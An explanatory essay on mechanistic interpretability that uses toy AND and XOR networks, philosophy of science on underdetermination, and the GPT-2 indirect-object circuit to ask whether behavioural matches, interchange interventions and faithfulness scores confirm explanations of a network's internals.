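# Does matching a neural network's behaviour confirm an explanation of its internals?

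## What it means for an explanation to match a network's behaviour

A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through layers of simple arithmetic. Engineers choose its layout, and a training procedure then adjusts its weights, the numbers that set how strongly each unit affects the next, until the network gives the right outputs on a large set of examples. Nobody writes the rules it follows, and although the trained network may work very well, a person can learn almost nothing about how it works by reading its weights. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that looks for an algorithm that people can follow and that the network actually carries out.

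Researchers usually support an explanation of a network's internals by showing that it matches the network's behaviour. They propose a way the network might solve its task, work out what the network would do if it worked that way, and check whether it does. Most sciences test hypotheses like this, but a wrong hypothesis can also make correct predictions. How serious this weakness is for neural networks depends on what the researchers matched and how easily a false explanation could have matched it too.

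From here on, an explanation means a claim about which algorithm a network carries out and where in the network its steps take place. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, call these parts the "what" and the "where". By their definition, two explanations of the same behaviour conflict if they differ on either part, even if their predicted outputs are all the same.

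### A network that computes AND

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, give an example small enough to check by hand. Their network takes two inputs, x1 and x2, each 1 for true or 0 for false, and should answer "true" only when both are true. Between input and output sit two units. The number that a part of a network produces while processing an input is its activation, and here the two activations are:

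h1 = 0.45·x1 + 0.05·x2

h2 = 0.05·x1 + 0.5·x2

The network adds h1 and h2, subtracts 1, and outputs "true" if the result is above zero. The result is 0.05 for the input (1, 1), so the network correctly outputs "true". The result is −0.5 for (1, 0), −0.45 for (0, 1) and −1 for (0, 0), so it correctly outputs "false" for all three.

A natural explanation is that h1 stores the first input, h2 stores the second, and the last step checks whether both are true. This seems plausible because the weights make each unit depend mainly on one input. Testing it requires an alignment map, which translates the network's activations into the variables of the proposed algorithm. Here the map pairs h1 with "first input" and h2 with "second input".

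The four right answers are an output match, meaning agreement on ordinary inputs. They don't distinguish this explanation from any other way of computing AND. An intervention match is more demanding because the explanation has to predict what the network does when someone alters its internals. Geiger and colleagues use a swap called an interchange intervention. They run the network on one input, the source, and record an activation. Then they run it on another input, the base, with the recorded activation pasted in.

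Suppose we swap h1, with (1, 0) as the source and (0, 1) as the base. According to the explanation, the network now has "true" from both the source and the base, so it should output "true". But it computes 0.45 + 0.5 − 1 = −0.05 and outputs "false".

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such swaps that come out as the algorithm predicts. For one variable of the algorithm, and n possible inputs:

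IIA = (1/n²) × (number of base–source pairs for which algorithm and network give the same output after the swap)

Four inputs make 16 ordered pairs, and swapping each of the two variables once per pair makes 32 swaps. Six of them fail, so the IIA is 81.25%. Geiger and colleagues then applied a single training step aimed at one of the failing swaps, which changed the weights slightly and raised the IIA to 100%. Without swaps, the networks before and after this step give the same answers to all four inputs, but the explanation is right only about the later one.

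A score of 81.25% is only slightly better than the 75% that a network would get by answering "false" to everything, since the algorithm predicts "false" after 24 of the 32 swaps. A comparison network like this, known to lack the mechanism that researchers are looking for, is called a null network. Eight of the 32 swaps also use the same input as base and source, so they change nothing. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) points out that when every swap is of this kind, IIA is just ordinary accuracy. The real test of the explanation is the four swaps in which the algorithm predicts a flip from "false" to "true", and the original network fails all four.

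### Circuits and their scores

In larger networks, researchers often first look for a circuit, the part of the network that they think produces a given behaviour, and only then ask what it computes. Their basic tool is ablation, which removes a component's contribution, for example by setting its activation to zero or to its average over many inputs. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe using the average as slightly more principled, because zero has no special meaning for an activation.

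They generally prefer activation patching, which replaces an activation with one from a different run. Suppose a language model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", and a researcher wants to know which parts recall the fact. She runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations. She then runs it on the Colosseum prompt, replaces one activation with the saved one, and measures how far the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". She repeats this for every component of interest. The choice of prompts limits what she can find. If she had saved the activations from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence instead, she would find the parts that track language and might miss the parts that recall landmarks.

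The direction of the patch also matters. Pasting activations from an altered prompt into a normal run tests whether a component is necessary, while pasting normal activations into the altered run tests whether it is sufficient. The two tests give different results in the AND network. With (1, 1) as the normal input and (0, 0) as the altered one, pasting the altered h1 into the normal run gives 0 + 0.55 − 1, which changes the output to "false". Pasting the normal h1 into the altered run gives 0.5 + 0 − 1, so the output is still "false". The same is true of h2. A researcher who ran only the sufficiency test, one unit at a time, would conclude that neither unit does anything. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that the pattern reverses for an OR network.

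Patching and interchange interventions perform the same operation on the network. A patching experiment can simply test whether the output changes, while an IIA test checks whether it changes as a particular algorithm predicts.

To test a whole circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and measure how much of the behaviour survives. Méloux and colleagues use the circuit error:

circuit error = 1 − (share of inputs on which circuit and full network give the same answer)

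A more common measure for language models is the faithfulness score. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) gives it in a plain form:

F = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m measures performance on the task, C is the circuit, M is the full network, and ∅ is the network with every component ablated. A score of 1 means that the circuit performs as well as the full network, and 0 means that it does no better than ∅. Researchers often use the logit difference for m, as *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) does. The logit difference is the gap between the network's raw scores for a right and a wrong answer.

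A circuit's faithfulness score can depend heavily on the choice of m. Suppose someone claims that h2 alone is the circuit for AND, and ablates h1 by fixing it at its average, 0.25. The network then outputs "false" for all four inputs. Its circuit error is only 0.25, because "false" is correct for three of the four inputs. If m is accuracy, the faithfulness score is 0, because the fully ablated network also outputs "false" every time. If m is the gap between the network's result on (1, 1) and its average result on the other inputs, the score is 0.52.

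Published definitions of faithfulness vary about as much. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, says faithfulness "is often defined ad hoc" and splits it into two measures. One gives higher scores to circuits made of components that help performance, while the other gives higher scores to circuits that behave more like the full network, including components that make the network worse. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) scores the gap between circuit and network, so lower is better. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) looks for circuits that contain 1–2% of a network's connections and recover at least 85% of its performance. Scores can also exceed 1. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a circuit with a faithfulness of 3.48 for a type of sentence that misleads readers at first. That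 circuit showed the measured preference far more strongly than the whole network did, so it describes the network poorly even if it performs well.

### How much a match should count

Evidence confirms an explanation when it makes the explanation more probable, and it does so when the evidence would be less likely if the explanation were false. The likelihood ratio measures this:

LR = P(match if the explanation is true) / P(match if the explanation is false)

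Multiplying the odds on the explanation before the test by this ratio gives the odds after it. Suppose an explanation starts with a probability of 0.2, or odds of 1 to 4, and a match has a probability of 0.95 if the explanation is true. If a match has a probability of 0.9 when the explanation is false, the ratio is about 1.06, and a successful test raises the explanation's probability from 0.2 to about 0.21. If a match has a probability of only 0.05 when the explanation is false, the ratio is 19, and the explanation's probability rises to about 0.83. The fit is equally good in both cases, so a researcher who reports only the fit leaves out the probability that distinguishes them, which is the probability of a match if the explanation is false.

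Failing the weak test would still cut the explanation's probability from 0.2 to about 0.11. An easy test can therefore count against an explanation even when passing it would barely raise the probability.

The probability of a match if the explanation is false is hard to estimate, because "false" covers every rival explanation, and each may predict the match with a different probability. Comparisons with null networks and random circuits help. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* tests whether a proposed circuit is more faithful than at least a set fraction of random circuits of the same size. A circuit that passes is unlikely to have scored well by luck, but passing does much less to rule out a carefully chosen rival. If two conflicting explanations each have a prior of 0.2 and give the match a probability of 0.95, while everything else gives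 it 0.05, a successful test raises both to about 0.46. The match is evidence for both explanations over the rest, but it doesn't help choose between them.

These probabilities also depend on assumptions that people often leave unstated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inductive Logic* argues that if two scientists still disagree widely about how likely a hypothesis makes the evidence after stating all their background assumptions, they must understand the hypothesis differently. The claim "This circuit performs the task" predicts hardly anything until its proponent specifies the inputs, the type of ablation and the measure of success.

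### Rival explanations and movable blame

Philosophers of science have long studied underdetermination, which occurs when the available evidence does not single out one of several incompatible explanations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* divides it into two problems that are easily confused.

Contrastive underdetermination is the problem that rival explanations can fit the same data. Infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points, and adding a point rules out many of them but still leaves infinitely many. In physics, Newton's mechanics makes the same predictions whether the universe as a whole is at rest or drifts at a constant speed. For neural networks, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, describe the problem in terms of equivalence classes, which are groups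 of hypotheses that researchers cannot tell apart through any available interaction with the model. Their example is a chatbot's refusal of harmful requests. If a researcher can predict refusal from the activations in some layer, she can say that the information is present there, but an earlier part of the network might cause both the activations and the refusal. If altering the layer changes the refusals, she can say that it has an effect under the conditions she tested. Neither result shows that she has found *the* refusal mechanism. In networks barely larger than the AND example, Méloux and colleagues found many conflicting explanations that all passed the standard tests.

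This problem affects interpretability as well as physics, because knowing every number in a network doesn't settle which higher-level description of those numbers is correct, and conflicting explanations differ in that description. Interpretability researchers do have a large advantage. Geiger and colleagues stress in their 2023 paper that researchers can measure and change every number in a network with perfect accuracy, which nobody can do with brains, economies or the weather. That is why the AND explanation could fail so cleanly.

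Holist underdetermination concerns failed tests. The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in the early twentieth century that no hypothesis can be tested alone. A prediction also relies on assumptions about the instruments and the surrounding conditions, so a failure shows that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is wrong, but not which. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory, rejected the assumption that there were only seven planets, and found Neptune. When Mercury strayed, they postulated another planet, Vulcan, but it does not exist, and explaining Mercury's orbit required Einstein's general relativity. The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended the argument to all knowledge, claiming that people can keep any belief "come what may" if they change enough of their other beliefs.

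When an explanation fails a test, interpretability researchers can blame many things other than the explanation. If ablating a supposedly vital component makes little difference, a backup component may have compensated; Heimersheim and Nanda cite a finding that backups made up about 70% of the lost effect. If a patch gives strange results, it may have pushed the network into a state that it never normally enters. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found tentative evidence that some methods of corrupting a prompt do this. This objection is weak for the failed swap in the AND network. No ordinary input produces h1 = 0.45 together with h2 = 0.5, but the retrained network enters equally unusual states and still passes every swap, so a network that works as the explanation claims can pass the test.

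That reply resembles an objection by the philosopher Larry Laudan, who argued that defenders of underdetermination treat what is logically possible as if it were reasonable. Anyone can save a hypothesis by changing another assumption, but there may be no good reason for the change. A defender of Quine can answer that standards of reasonableness are also beliefs, and so open to revision. Still, Laudan's point seems more useful to a researcher who has to choose between two explanations of a circuit.

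Laudan also addressed the contrastive problem, in work with Jarrett Leplin in 1991. They argued that two theories are tied only relative to the instruments and background assumptions of the day, and that new instruments or assumptions can break the tie. Interchange interventions, for example, distinguished the two AND networks, whose outputs were identical. Laudan and Leplin also argued that a theory can be supported by evidence other than its own consequences. Two theories can make the same predictions while only one of them follows from a broader theory that has independent support. Similarly, what researchers know about how training shapes networks, or about similar mechanisms elsewhere, could support an explanation of a network even if a rival matched every output and every swap.

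Critics reply that deciding between two theories that fit the evidence equally well does not prevent another such rival from appearing. The philosopher Kyle Stanford argues from the history of science that researchers have repeatedly failed to think of the theory that would replace their own, even though the evidence they already had supported the later theory well. Others, such as Philip Kitcher, want to see an actual rival before they give up any confidence. Tulodziecki (2025) notes in *Underdetermination and Theoretical Virtues* that fitting the data is not enough to make a theory a serious rival, and uses conspiracy theories as an example. She also doubts that simplicity and similar virtues can generally settle hard cases, because serious rivals tend to have virtues of their own. In interpretability, Kitcher's demand is often easy to meet, because researchers can produce thousands of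 rival explanations for a small enough network.

### Instruments that rest on theories

So far this section has treated activations as plain facts, which they are in the AND network. In a large model, researchers usually read them through further tools, such as a probe, which is a small model trained to read a property of the input or the situation from a network's activations. Philosophers speak of theory-dependence when an instrument's design, or the reading of its output, relies on assumptions that could be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science* applies the same worry to the models that scientists use to interpret their data. A test can become circular if a theory shapes the observations that are supposed to test it. Kosso (1998), in *Observation*, describes how to avoid this circularity, since an observation may depend on some theory without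 depending on the one under test.

Two philosophers named Chalmers have done work relevant to these questions. Alan Chalmers, a philosopher of science, studied early electron-microscope images of defects in crystals. He argued that these images could strongly support a theory even though reading them required a theory of the microscope. David Chalmers, a philosopher of mind, has worked on what it takes for a physical system to implement a computation and, more recently, on how one might read beliefs from the internal states of AI systems.

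## A small XOR network whose explanations can all be listed

Méloux and colleagues trained networks so small that they could try almost every false explanation and see how many would pass a test, which nobody can do in a large model. Their main example computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. It has two hidden layers of three neurons each between the inputs and the output. They considered only explanations that were arrangements of logic gates, such as AND, OR and NOT, with neurons holding the gates' results (0 or 1).

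### Two algorithms with the same outputs

XOR can come from simpler gates in more than one way. Call (a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b) the either-not-both algorithm, and (a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a) the one-alone algorithm. Working through the four inputs gives:

| a, b | a OR b | a AND b | Either-not-both output | a AND NOT b | b AND NOT a | One-alone output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
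| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two algorithms give the same output in every row, but their intermediate results carry different information. The either-not-both algorithm has the same intermediate results for (0, 1) and (1, 0), so they don't show which input was true. The one-alone algorithm's intermediate results do show this, but they are the same for (0, 0) and (1, 1), so they don't show whether both inputs were true or neither was.

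The two algorithms give the same output on every ordinary input, but swapping activations between runs can distinguish them. Suppose a researcher copies one neuron's activation from a run on (1, 1) into a run on (0, 0). If the neuron holds "a OR b" in the either-not-both algorithm, the network now has 1 for "a OR b" and 0 for "a AND b", so it should output 1. If the neuron holds "a AND NOT b" in the one-alone algorithm, its value is 0 in both runs, so the output should stay at 0. One neuron therefore can't have an IIA of 1 for both claims. This doesn't rule out both algorithms passing at different places in the same network.

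### Two ways to search

Méloux and colleagues searched in two directions, which correspond to the two main ways of working in the field.

The circuit-first search starts with the "where", running every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed and keeping those with a circuit error of zero. It then interprets each of these perfect circuits one neuron at a time. A cutoff divides a neuron's activations into 0s and 1s, and a gate fits if it produces those values from the values of the neuron's inputs. When several cutoffs or gates fit, the search follows all of them.

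The algorithm-first search starts with a formula for XOR, tries placing its intermediate steps in different sets of neurons, and keeps the placements that have an IIA of 1.

The circuit-first search found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or 45,543 explanations in total. This is an undercount, because the search didn't consider explanations in which a gate's result is spread over several neurons. For the algorithm-first search, Méloux and colleagues tried only two formulas on this network and found 159 perfect placements, including some for each formula. A researcher who found only one of these explanations could have reported a perfect match.

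### What changes the number of explanations

They then repeated the searches on many small networks, varying one thing at a time:

| Variation | Circuit-first explanations | Algorithm-first explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers grow from 2 to 5 neurons | Median rises from 38 to 910,000 | Median rises from 8 to 3,700 |
| Network learns 1 to 6 gates at once | Fall up to 4 gates, then no clear change | Fall up to 4 gates, then no clear change |
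| Training inputs include random noise | Average rises from 107,000 to 285,000 | No clear change (9.9 on average) |
| Some inputs appear more often in training | Rise as training becomes more uneven | No clear change |
| Training continues to a lower error | Fewer only if training stops very early | Slightly fewer algorithms at very low error |

The medians in the top row exclude networks for which a search found nothing. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect placement, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

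Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations. Méloux and colleagues had expected this, since a network with more tasks has less spare capacity for each. Noise reduced the average number of perfect circuits from 52.3 to 28.6 but raised the number of interpretations per circuit from 2,270 to 16,400.

Without noise, the circuit-first search left about 107,000 explanations per network, while the algorithm-first search left about ten, covering 2.7 algorithms on average. Part of this gap is probably because the searches allowed different formulas (the algorithm-first search considered only 56 for XOR). But the algorithm-first search also requires explanations to match the network under interventions, whereas the circuit-first search interprets activations only on ordinary inputs.

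Méloux and colleagues tested whether larger networks also have multiple perfect circuits by training one to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. It had 784 inputs, two layers of 128 neurons, and a narrow final part small enough to search completely, where they found 3,209 perfect circuits. If the earlier layers contain even one perfect circuit, it can be combined with any of the 3,209. Size alone evidently doesn't make a circuit unique, although the test gives little evidence of how many perfect circuits a network without such a narrow end would have.

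### Whether the explanations conflict

Nearly all of these explanations conflict under the definition that Méloux and colleagues use. Many of the conflicts seem mild, though, judging from a second XOR network for which they print some of the explanations in full.

This network has 59 perfect circuits with 114,230 interpretations between them. One circuit, with two neurons in each hidden layer, has 24 interpretations. In half of them, a certain neuron in the first hidden layer means "not both inputs are true", and in the other half it means "neither input is true". Both fit because the neuron's activation has three levels: high when neither input is true, lower when one is, and lowest when both are. A low cutoff gives "not both" and a high cutoff gives "neither". Both labels are accurate but coarse, because the neuron tracks how many inputs are true. The search could not return this better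 description because it allowed only two values per neuron.

The 24 interpretations also contain only six different assignments of 0s and 1s to the neurons. Each assignment appears in four versions, which differ only on combinations of neuron values that no ordinary input produces. In one group of four, a neuron p in the second hidden layer is 1 when the inputs are equal, and its neighbour q is 1 when they differ. The output gate could be "q", "NOT p", "q AND NOT p" or "q OR NOT p". Since p and q never have the same value on ordinary inputs, all four gates give XOR.

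Two swaps could separate them. Copying p from a run on (0, 1) into a run on (0, 0) makes p and q both 0, and copying it from (0, 0) into (0, 1) makes them both 1:

| Output gate | Output when p = q = 0 | Output when p = q = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| q | 0 | 1 |
| NOT p | 1 | 0 |
| q AND NOT p | 0 | 0 |
| q OR NOT p | 1 | 1 |

The four gates do conflict, then, but only until someone runs two more experiments.

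In the algorithm-first search on the same network, only four of the 56 formulas passed the swap tests, in 12 placements. The four formulas form two pairs whose members differ only by exchanging 0 and 1 in the intermediate steps. The longer pair computes XOR and then adds a redundant check that at least one input is true. All four formulas use "a OR b" and "a AND b", and none uses the steps of the one-alone algorithm. Every placement puts "a AND b" in the same neuron, but the swaps did not determine the location of "a OR b", for which two neurons passed.

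### Too little evidence or too many pathways

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes two reasons why several explanations can fit. One is underspecification, which means there is too little evidence to choose between them. The four output gates are an example, because ordinary inputs never produce the cases on which they disagree. Joshi and colleagues compare this to having two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. You can tell them apart with a magnet, but not by looking at them or weighing them.

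Overdetermination means that the network actually contains several pathways, each sufficient for the behaviour. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. A network copies its single input X into two neurons, A and B, and outputs A OR B. If a researcher ablates either neuron by setting it to zero, the other still gives the right output. The circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} therefore all have perfect faithfulness. Preferring the smallest circuit leaves a tie between {A} and {B}, and no reasonable preference can break it, because the two neurons play identical roles.

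Intervening on the neurons can rule out some of these explanations. With X at 0, setting A to 1 makes the network output 1, whereas an explanation on which only B matters predicts 0. Setting B to 1 instead rules out the explanation on which only A matters in the same way. Only {A, B} passes both tests. In this example the researcher knew which neurons to alter, but in a large network, finding the right interventions takes most of the effort.

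The claim that a circuit can compute XOR on its own may be true of all 85 perfect circuits at once. The circuits are competing explanations only if each is also claimed to be the only place where the network computes XOR, and a circuit error of zero is no evidence for that claim.

In larger networks it is harder to tell whether two circuits are rivals, but different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) examines 30 recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, all trained to apply XOR repeatedly along a string of bits. All 30 always give the right answer, but they differ in how many units they need to carry the running answer. A swap-based test found that the smallest group that does so has two units in ten networks, three units in nineteen networks and four units in one network.

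But circuits that look different may also belong to one mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, using common words for some circuits and rare words for others. The circuits contained different connections, but those found with one kind of word generally worked on the others too. A core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of circuit performance in every model except the smallest. The same tests detected a difference in small networks built to use separate components for two rules, so the lack of such a difference in the language models is not just due to insensitive tests.

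Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, reached nearly the opposite result for one task in the language model GPT-2 small. Across thousands of combinations of published settings, the median pair of circuits shared only 4% of its connections, and the circuits' functions agreed barely more than chance would predict. But a third of the circuits had only ten of the model's 32,491 connections, so some of the disagreement may come from poor circuits rather than good alternatives. The model's confidence may also matter. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests every subset of chosen groups of neurons in three families of language models, and finds that alternatives are common when a model has low confidence in its answer and less common when it has high confidence.

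### The realist's reply

A realist holds that the network carries out one particular algorithm, and that researchers who find several candidates should look for better criteria for choosing among them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call this target the ur-explanation and argue that it is unique. They hold that an explanation must give the right outputs and that its steps must match the network's activations layer by layer.

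Their argument adapts a well-known defence of scientific realism, which holds that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were far from the truth. In their version, it would be a strange coincidence for an explanation to be badly wrong if it predicts the activations at every layer and those activations respond to interventions as representations should.

The XOR results weaken this argument considerably. A match is a strange coincidence only if few wrong explanations would achieve it, and in the XOR network tens of thousands of explanations fit the activations at every layer of their circuits. At most one of them can be the ur-explanation. The realist can answer that many of the others are approximately right, like the two labels for the neuron that tracks how many inputs are true. That seems correct for some of them, but a realist who gives this answer can no longer use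 fit to single out one explanation.

Realists can also appeal to explanatory virtues, which *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) defines as properties that reliably indicate truth. The paper ranks simplicity, being hard to vary, and fruitfulness as the three most important for choosing between explanations.

Simplicity has at least three measures: the number of things an explanation posits, the length of its description, and the length of the shortest program that generates it. For XOR, even the number of gates depends on which operations count as a single gate. With only AND, OR and NOT, the either-not-both algorithm needs four gates and the one-alone algorithm needs five. If "x AND NOT y" counts as one gate, as it does in the circuit-first search, both need three. It is also unclear why training should favour the shorter formula. Méloux and colleagues report that neither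 simplicity nor sparsity singled out one explanation in their experiments.

An explanation is hard to vary if no small change improves it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi make this precise with a score:

hv(E) = log(accuracy of E) − complexity of E

An explanation is hard to vary if it scores higher than any explanation close to it. All 24 interpretations of the example circuit are equally accurate on the four inputs, so the score ranks them by complexity alone, and the problem of how to measure complexity remains.

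Fruitfulness, which is success on data that played no part in forming the explanation, is the most helpful virtue here. Testing it requires another experiment. XOR has no new inputs to test, but researchers can try new interventions, including the two swaps that separate the output gates.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's most promising method, compact proofs, uses an explanation to prove a minimum accuracy for the network. An explanation rates better if the proof is short and the proven minimum is high. This could be valuable where checking every input is impossible. But an XOR network has only four inputs, and running it on all of them proves that it is right, so even a perfect explanation saves almost no work.

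Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter criterion from the theory of causal abstraction, under which an explanation should account for all of the network's states and justify whatever it leaves out. In the example with two copies of X, this gives a principled reason to prefer {A, B} over {A}, which ignores a neuron that can change the output.

### The pragmatist's reply

A pragmatist doesn't need a unique explanation, only one that predicts the network's behaviour and helps people control it. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen's constructive empiricism is similar. On this view, accepting a theory means believing that it is right about everything observable, while staying neutral about the rest. A constructive empiricist could use the either-not-both algorithm without believing that the network "really" computes XOR that way. The line between observable and unobservable is unusual here, because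 researchers can observe every activation but not which algorithm the activations implement.

Any of the explanations will do for predicting the output on the four inputs, but the choice between them can matter for control. Suppose an engineer wants to turn XOR into OR by fixing one intermediate result. In the either-not-both algorithm, she can hold "a AND b" at 0, which leaves "a OR b" as the output. In the one-alone algorithm, she can't do this by fixing either intermediate result. Fixing one at 1 makes the output always 1, and fixing one at 0 makes the network miss a case it should detect. The two explanations therefore imply different ways to control the network, and a pragmatist has a practical reason to find out which of them work.

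An IIA of 1 is good evidence of control over the tested swaps. The circuit-first interpretations have no such support, so a pragmatist should trust them less, even though they fit just as well. The pragmatist also needs to know when success will carry over to new conditions. Joshi and colleagues argue that success on a chosen measure doesn't show this by itself, and that researchers also need causal assumptions.

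Méloux and colleagues cite a dispute that depended on these goals. Critics of one method warned that its interventions could work by activating normally dormant pathways, and so misrepresent the mechanism. Its defenders replied, among other things, that its explanations still allowed prediction and control. Both sides can be right, because intervening on a pathway may control the network's behaviour even if the network doesn't normally use that pathway.

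### The pluralist's reply

A pluralist accepts several explanations because they serve different purposes. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, reject the assumption that a network has "One True Decomposition" into parts. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, cells and molecules without treating any one level as the real one. Williams and colleagues think researchers should likewise judge ways of dividing up a network by how well they support understanding, prediction and intervention.

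This works well for some of the XOR explanations. "Not both" and "neither" are two summaries of one three-level activation, and each may be convenient for a different purpose. Formulas that differ only by swapping 0 and 1 are also harmless alternatives. Méloux and colleagues compare their results to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which posit different entities but make the same predictions, and the comparison suits these pairs.

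Pluralism suits the four output gates less well. They describe the same neurons at the same level and answer the same question, but predict different results for the same two swaps. Méloux and colleagues deliberately fixed the purpose and the kind of simplification, so that different aims could not account for a disagreement. A pluralist can keep all four gates until someone runs the swaps, but at most one of them can predict both results correctly.

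## The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 and how its match is scored

Researchers studying a language model usually propose one circuit and test it. The best-known example comes from GPT-2 small, released in 2019. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model predicts "Mary", the indirect object. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) proposed that the model finds the names in the sentence, discards the repeated one, and outputs the other.

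### The proposed circuit

GPT-2 small reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its attention heads move information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a head "attends" most to the tokens from which it takes the most. The model has 144 heads. Wang and colleagues put 26 of them in the circuit and sorted these into seven classes:

| Class | Heads | Proposed job |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the next token |
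| Duplicate-token | 3 | At the second "John", look back to the first and signal its position |
| Induction | 4 | Send the same signal by another route, using the previous-token heads |
| S-inhibition | 4 | At the last token, use the signal to steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | Attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Attend to names in the same way, but lower their scores |
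| Backup name mover | 8 | Copy the name if the main name movers are missing |

Wang and colleagues found these heads by working backwards from the output with path patching, a form of activation patching that changes a head's output only along chosen routes. They took the replacement activations from the same sentences with the names changed to three unrelated ones, so that no name appeared twice.

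The evidence is strongest for the name movers, which on average gave 59% of their attention to the right name. When Wang and colleagues simulated full attention to a single name, that name was among the head's top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Patching the S-inhibition heads made the name movers attend more to the first "John", as the explanation predicts. The duplicate-token and induction heads have weaker support, because Wang and colleagues skipped some planned checks for lack of time. They also left the MLP layers, the model's other main components, largely unexplained, although the model fails at the task without them.

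### Three tests and their scores

Wang and colleagues measured performance by the average logit difference between the right and the wrong name. It was 3.56 for the full model. With every head outside the circuit ablated, it was about 3.10, which gives the circuit a faithfulness of 87%. (This is a plain ratio, without the correction for a fully ablated model.)

They knew that this score could miss parts of the mechanism. When they removed all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because the backup heads took over. So they added a completeness test, which removes the same set of heads K from both the circuit C and the full model M:

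incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

Here F is the average logit difference. If the circuit contains everything the model uses, the result should be small for every K. It was small when K was a random set or a whole class of heads. But a search for the worst sets found values up to 3.09, almost as large as the model's entire logit difference. Removing the same heads can therefore affect the circuit and the model very differently.

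The minimality test checks whether each head in the circuit matters. For every head, Wang and colleagues found a situation in which removing it changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value, which is a low threshold.

"Interpretability in the Wild" also scored a simpler circuit that left out the backup and negative heads, among others. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, so by faithfulness alone it was at least as good as the paper's preferred circuit. Removing random sets or whole classes of heads showed that it was less complete than the preferred circuit, but the two did about equally badly under the worst-case search.

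More recent work often uses a completeness test that takes less compute. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) ablates the whole circuit once and checks that the model then does no better than if everything were ablated. This test would detect a second pathway left intact outside the circuit, but it doesn't include the partial removals on which the indirect-object circuit did worst.

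The explanation also yielded a correct prediction. If the model detects repeated names, a second mention of "Mary" should make it more likely to choose the wrong name. When Wang and colleagues added one, the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one on 23.4% of prompts, up from 0.7%. An extra mention of "John" instead lowered the figure to 0.4%. This is good evidence that repetition matters, since many other explanations would not predict it. It is weaker evidence for these particular heads, or even for the three-step algorithm, because a model that simply favoured the less frequent name would behave similarly.

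### How the ablation changes the score

Ablating a component requires a decision about what to put in its place. Suppose a model computes its preference for the right name as g × d. The part g is 1 when the sentence calls for a name and 0 when it doesn't. The part d identifies the right name and contributes a preference of 2 for it. Someone claims that d alone is the circuit, so she ablates g. Assume that ablating both parts leaves no preference:

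| Replacement for g | Value of g | Preference for the right name | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Average over ordinary text, if 1 token in 10 calls for a name | 0.1 | 0.2 | 10% |
| Average over indirect-object prompts | 1 | 2 | 100% |

Every row uses the same model and circuit. An average keeps whatever its prompts have in common, and every indirect-object prompt calls for a name. Averaging over the original prompts would have kept the information that a name appears twice, so Wang and colleagues averaged over the prompts with three unrelated names.

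Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, identified six choices in such a test, including the replacement value, the unit ablated, and whether to ablate at every token. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same six choices. They then varied the test of the indirect-object circuit, and gave some of the results as rounded figures in a blog post, *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust*:

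| Change to the test | Effect on faithfulness |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections between heads instead of whole heads | Rises from 87% to nearly 150% |
| Use activations from single prompts instead of averages | Falls |
| Ablate at every token instead of only where the circuit allows it | Falls |
| Score only prompts that name the repeated person first | Higher than for the opposite order |
| Average over more prompts to get the replacement values | Rises; about four prompts reproduce the 87% |
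| Compute a percentage for each prompt before averaging | Rises substantially |

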